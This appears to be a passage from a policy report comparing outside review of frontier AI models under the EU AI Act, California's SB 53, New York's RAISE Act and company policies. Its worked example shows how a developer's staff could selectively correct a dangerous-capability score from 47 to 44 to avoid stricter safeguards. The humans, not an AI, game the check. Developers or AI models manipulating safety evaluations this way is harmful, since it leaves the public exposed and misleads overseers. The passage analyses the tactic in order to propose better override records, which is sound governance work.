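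Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to use independent evaluators as well as their own testers. They choose the evaluators themselves, and can do without them if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search properly and find nobody qualified. The EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, is much stronger because it lets the European Commission appoint its own experts, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, companies don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

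California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they don't have to use any. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

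| | Who picks the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Can the reviewer block a release? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic, with its trust's approval | The report, almost unredacted | No | None in the policy |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Nearly what its own risk staff see | No | None |
| OpenAI's outside experts | OpenAI, if it wants any | What OpenAI shares | No | None |
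| EU code and AI Act | The developer, or the Commission for its own inquiries | Enough access to test the model | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| SB 53 | The developer, if it uses any | No fixed minimum | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The developer, if it uses any | No fixed minimum | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

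The American penalties are small compared with the cost of a delay. In the earlier illustration, a delay cost a developer $50 million, fifty times the largest Californian penalty for one violation. The company would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the penalty.

The two state laws also depend heavily on what companies write in their own frameworks. Williams and Freund observe that these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's law. If a state punishes a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less. It also has a reason to avoid precise thresholds, which would give the attorney general a better case, and to use words such as "significantly" that it can later interpret as it likes.

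### A record for a model that scored 47

Written reasons would be more useful if companies recorded each override in a standard form. Suppose the developer of the model that completed 47 of 100 biology tasks has published a threshold of 50 and a safety margin of five points. The rule requires action at 45, so the model belongs in the higher tier. But a competitor is about to launch, and the developer wants to release its model with the lower tier's safeguards.

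Staff find three of the model's correct answers on a public website. They count those answers as wrong, which reduces the score to 44, and the release committee approves the lower tier. The committee's record might look like this.

| Entry | What the committee writes |
|---|---|
| Result under the rule | 47, with action required at 45: higher tier |
| New evidence | Three correct answers were on a public website; corrected score 44 |
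| Why the rule missed it | The scoring rules don't mention published answers |
| Direction of the change | Favourable, from the higher tier to the lower |
| Dissent | One tester objects that four other tasks failed because a tool crashed, and nobody has rerun them |
| Outside confirmation | None before release |
| Date for checking the outcome | To be decided |

The dissent shows that staff had looked for errors that made the score too high and ignored a known error that made it too low. If the model completed the four crashed tasks on a second attempt, its score would be 48 even without the three memorised answers. A committee that published only the evidence and the explanation would still seem careful, because the evidence is true and the explanation is reasonable.

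Staff could also get a different result by leaving out the three tasks with memorised answers instead of counting them as failures. This method is also fair, because a memorised answer doesn't show that the model would have failed the task without it. The model would then have passed 44 of 97 tasks, or 45.4 per cent, and stayed in the higher tier. If it had also completed the four crashed tasks, it would have scored 49.5 per cent.

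The missing outside confirmation and date suggest pressure more directly. Staff could have rerun four tasks in a day and written three replacement questions in perhaps a week. A committee that skips such quick checks just before a competitor's launch may be afraid of the results. An honest committee could also be short of time, but it could keep the model in the higher tier until the checks were done.

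The direction entry is of little use in a single case, because some favourable corrections are right, but it becomes more useful as records accumulate. If favourable and cautious overrides were equally likely, at least nine of ten overrides would be favourable only about 1 per cent of the time. A company with such a record would have to explain it, though the explanation might be innocent, such as a test with many leaked answers.

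The form has its own weaknesses. A tester might not object in writing if the manager who wants the release will read the objection. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a dissent could go through a similar channel. A company could also avoid the form by treating the correction as part of scoring, so that the first official result is 44 and the change doesn't count as an override. The record therefore has to start with the first complete score and give the date staff began looking for errors.

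The timing of outside review also matters. An outside evaluator who saw this record before the launch could ask for the four tasks to be rerun. If the evaluator saw it three months later, the tasks could still be rerun, but people would already have been using the model with the weaker safeguards.
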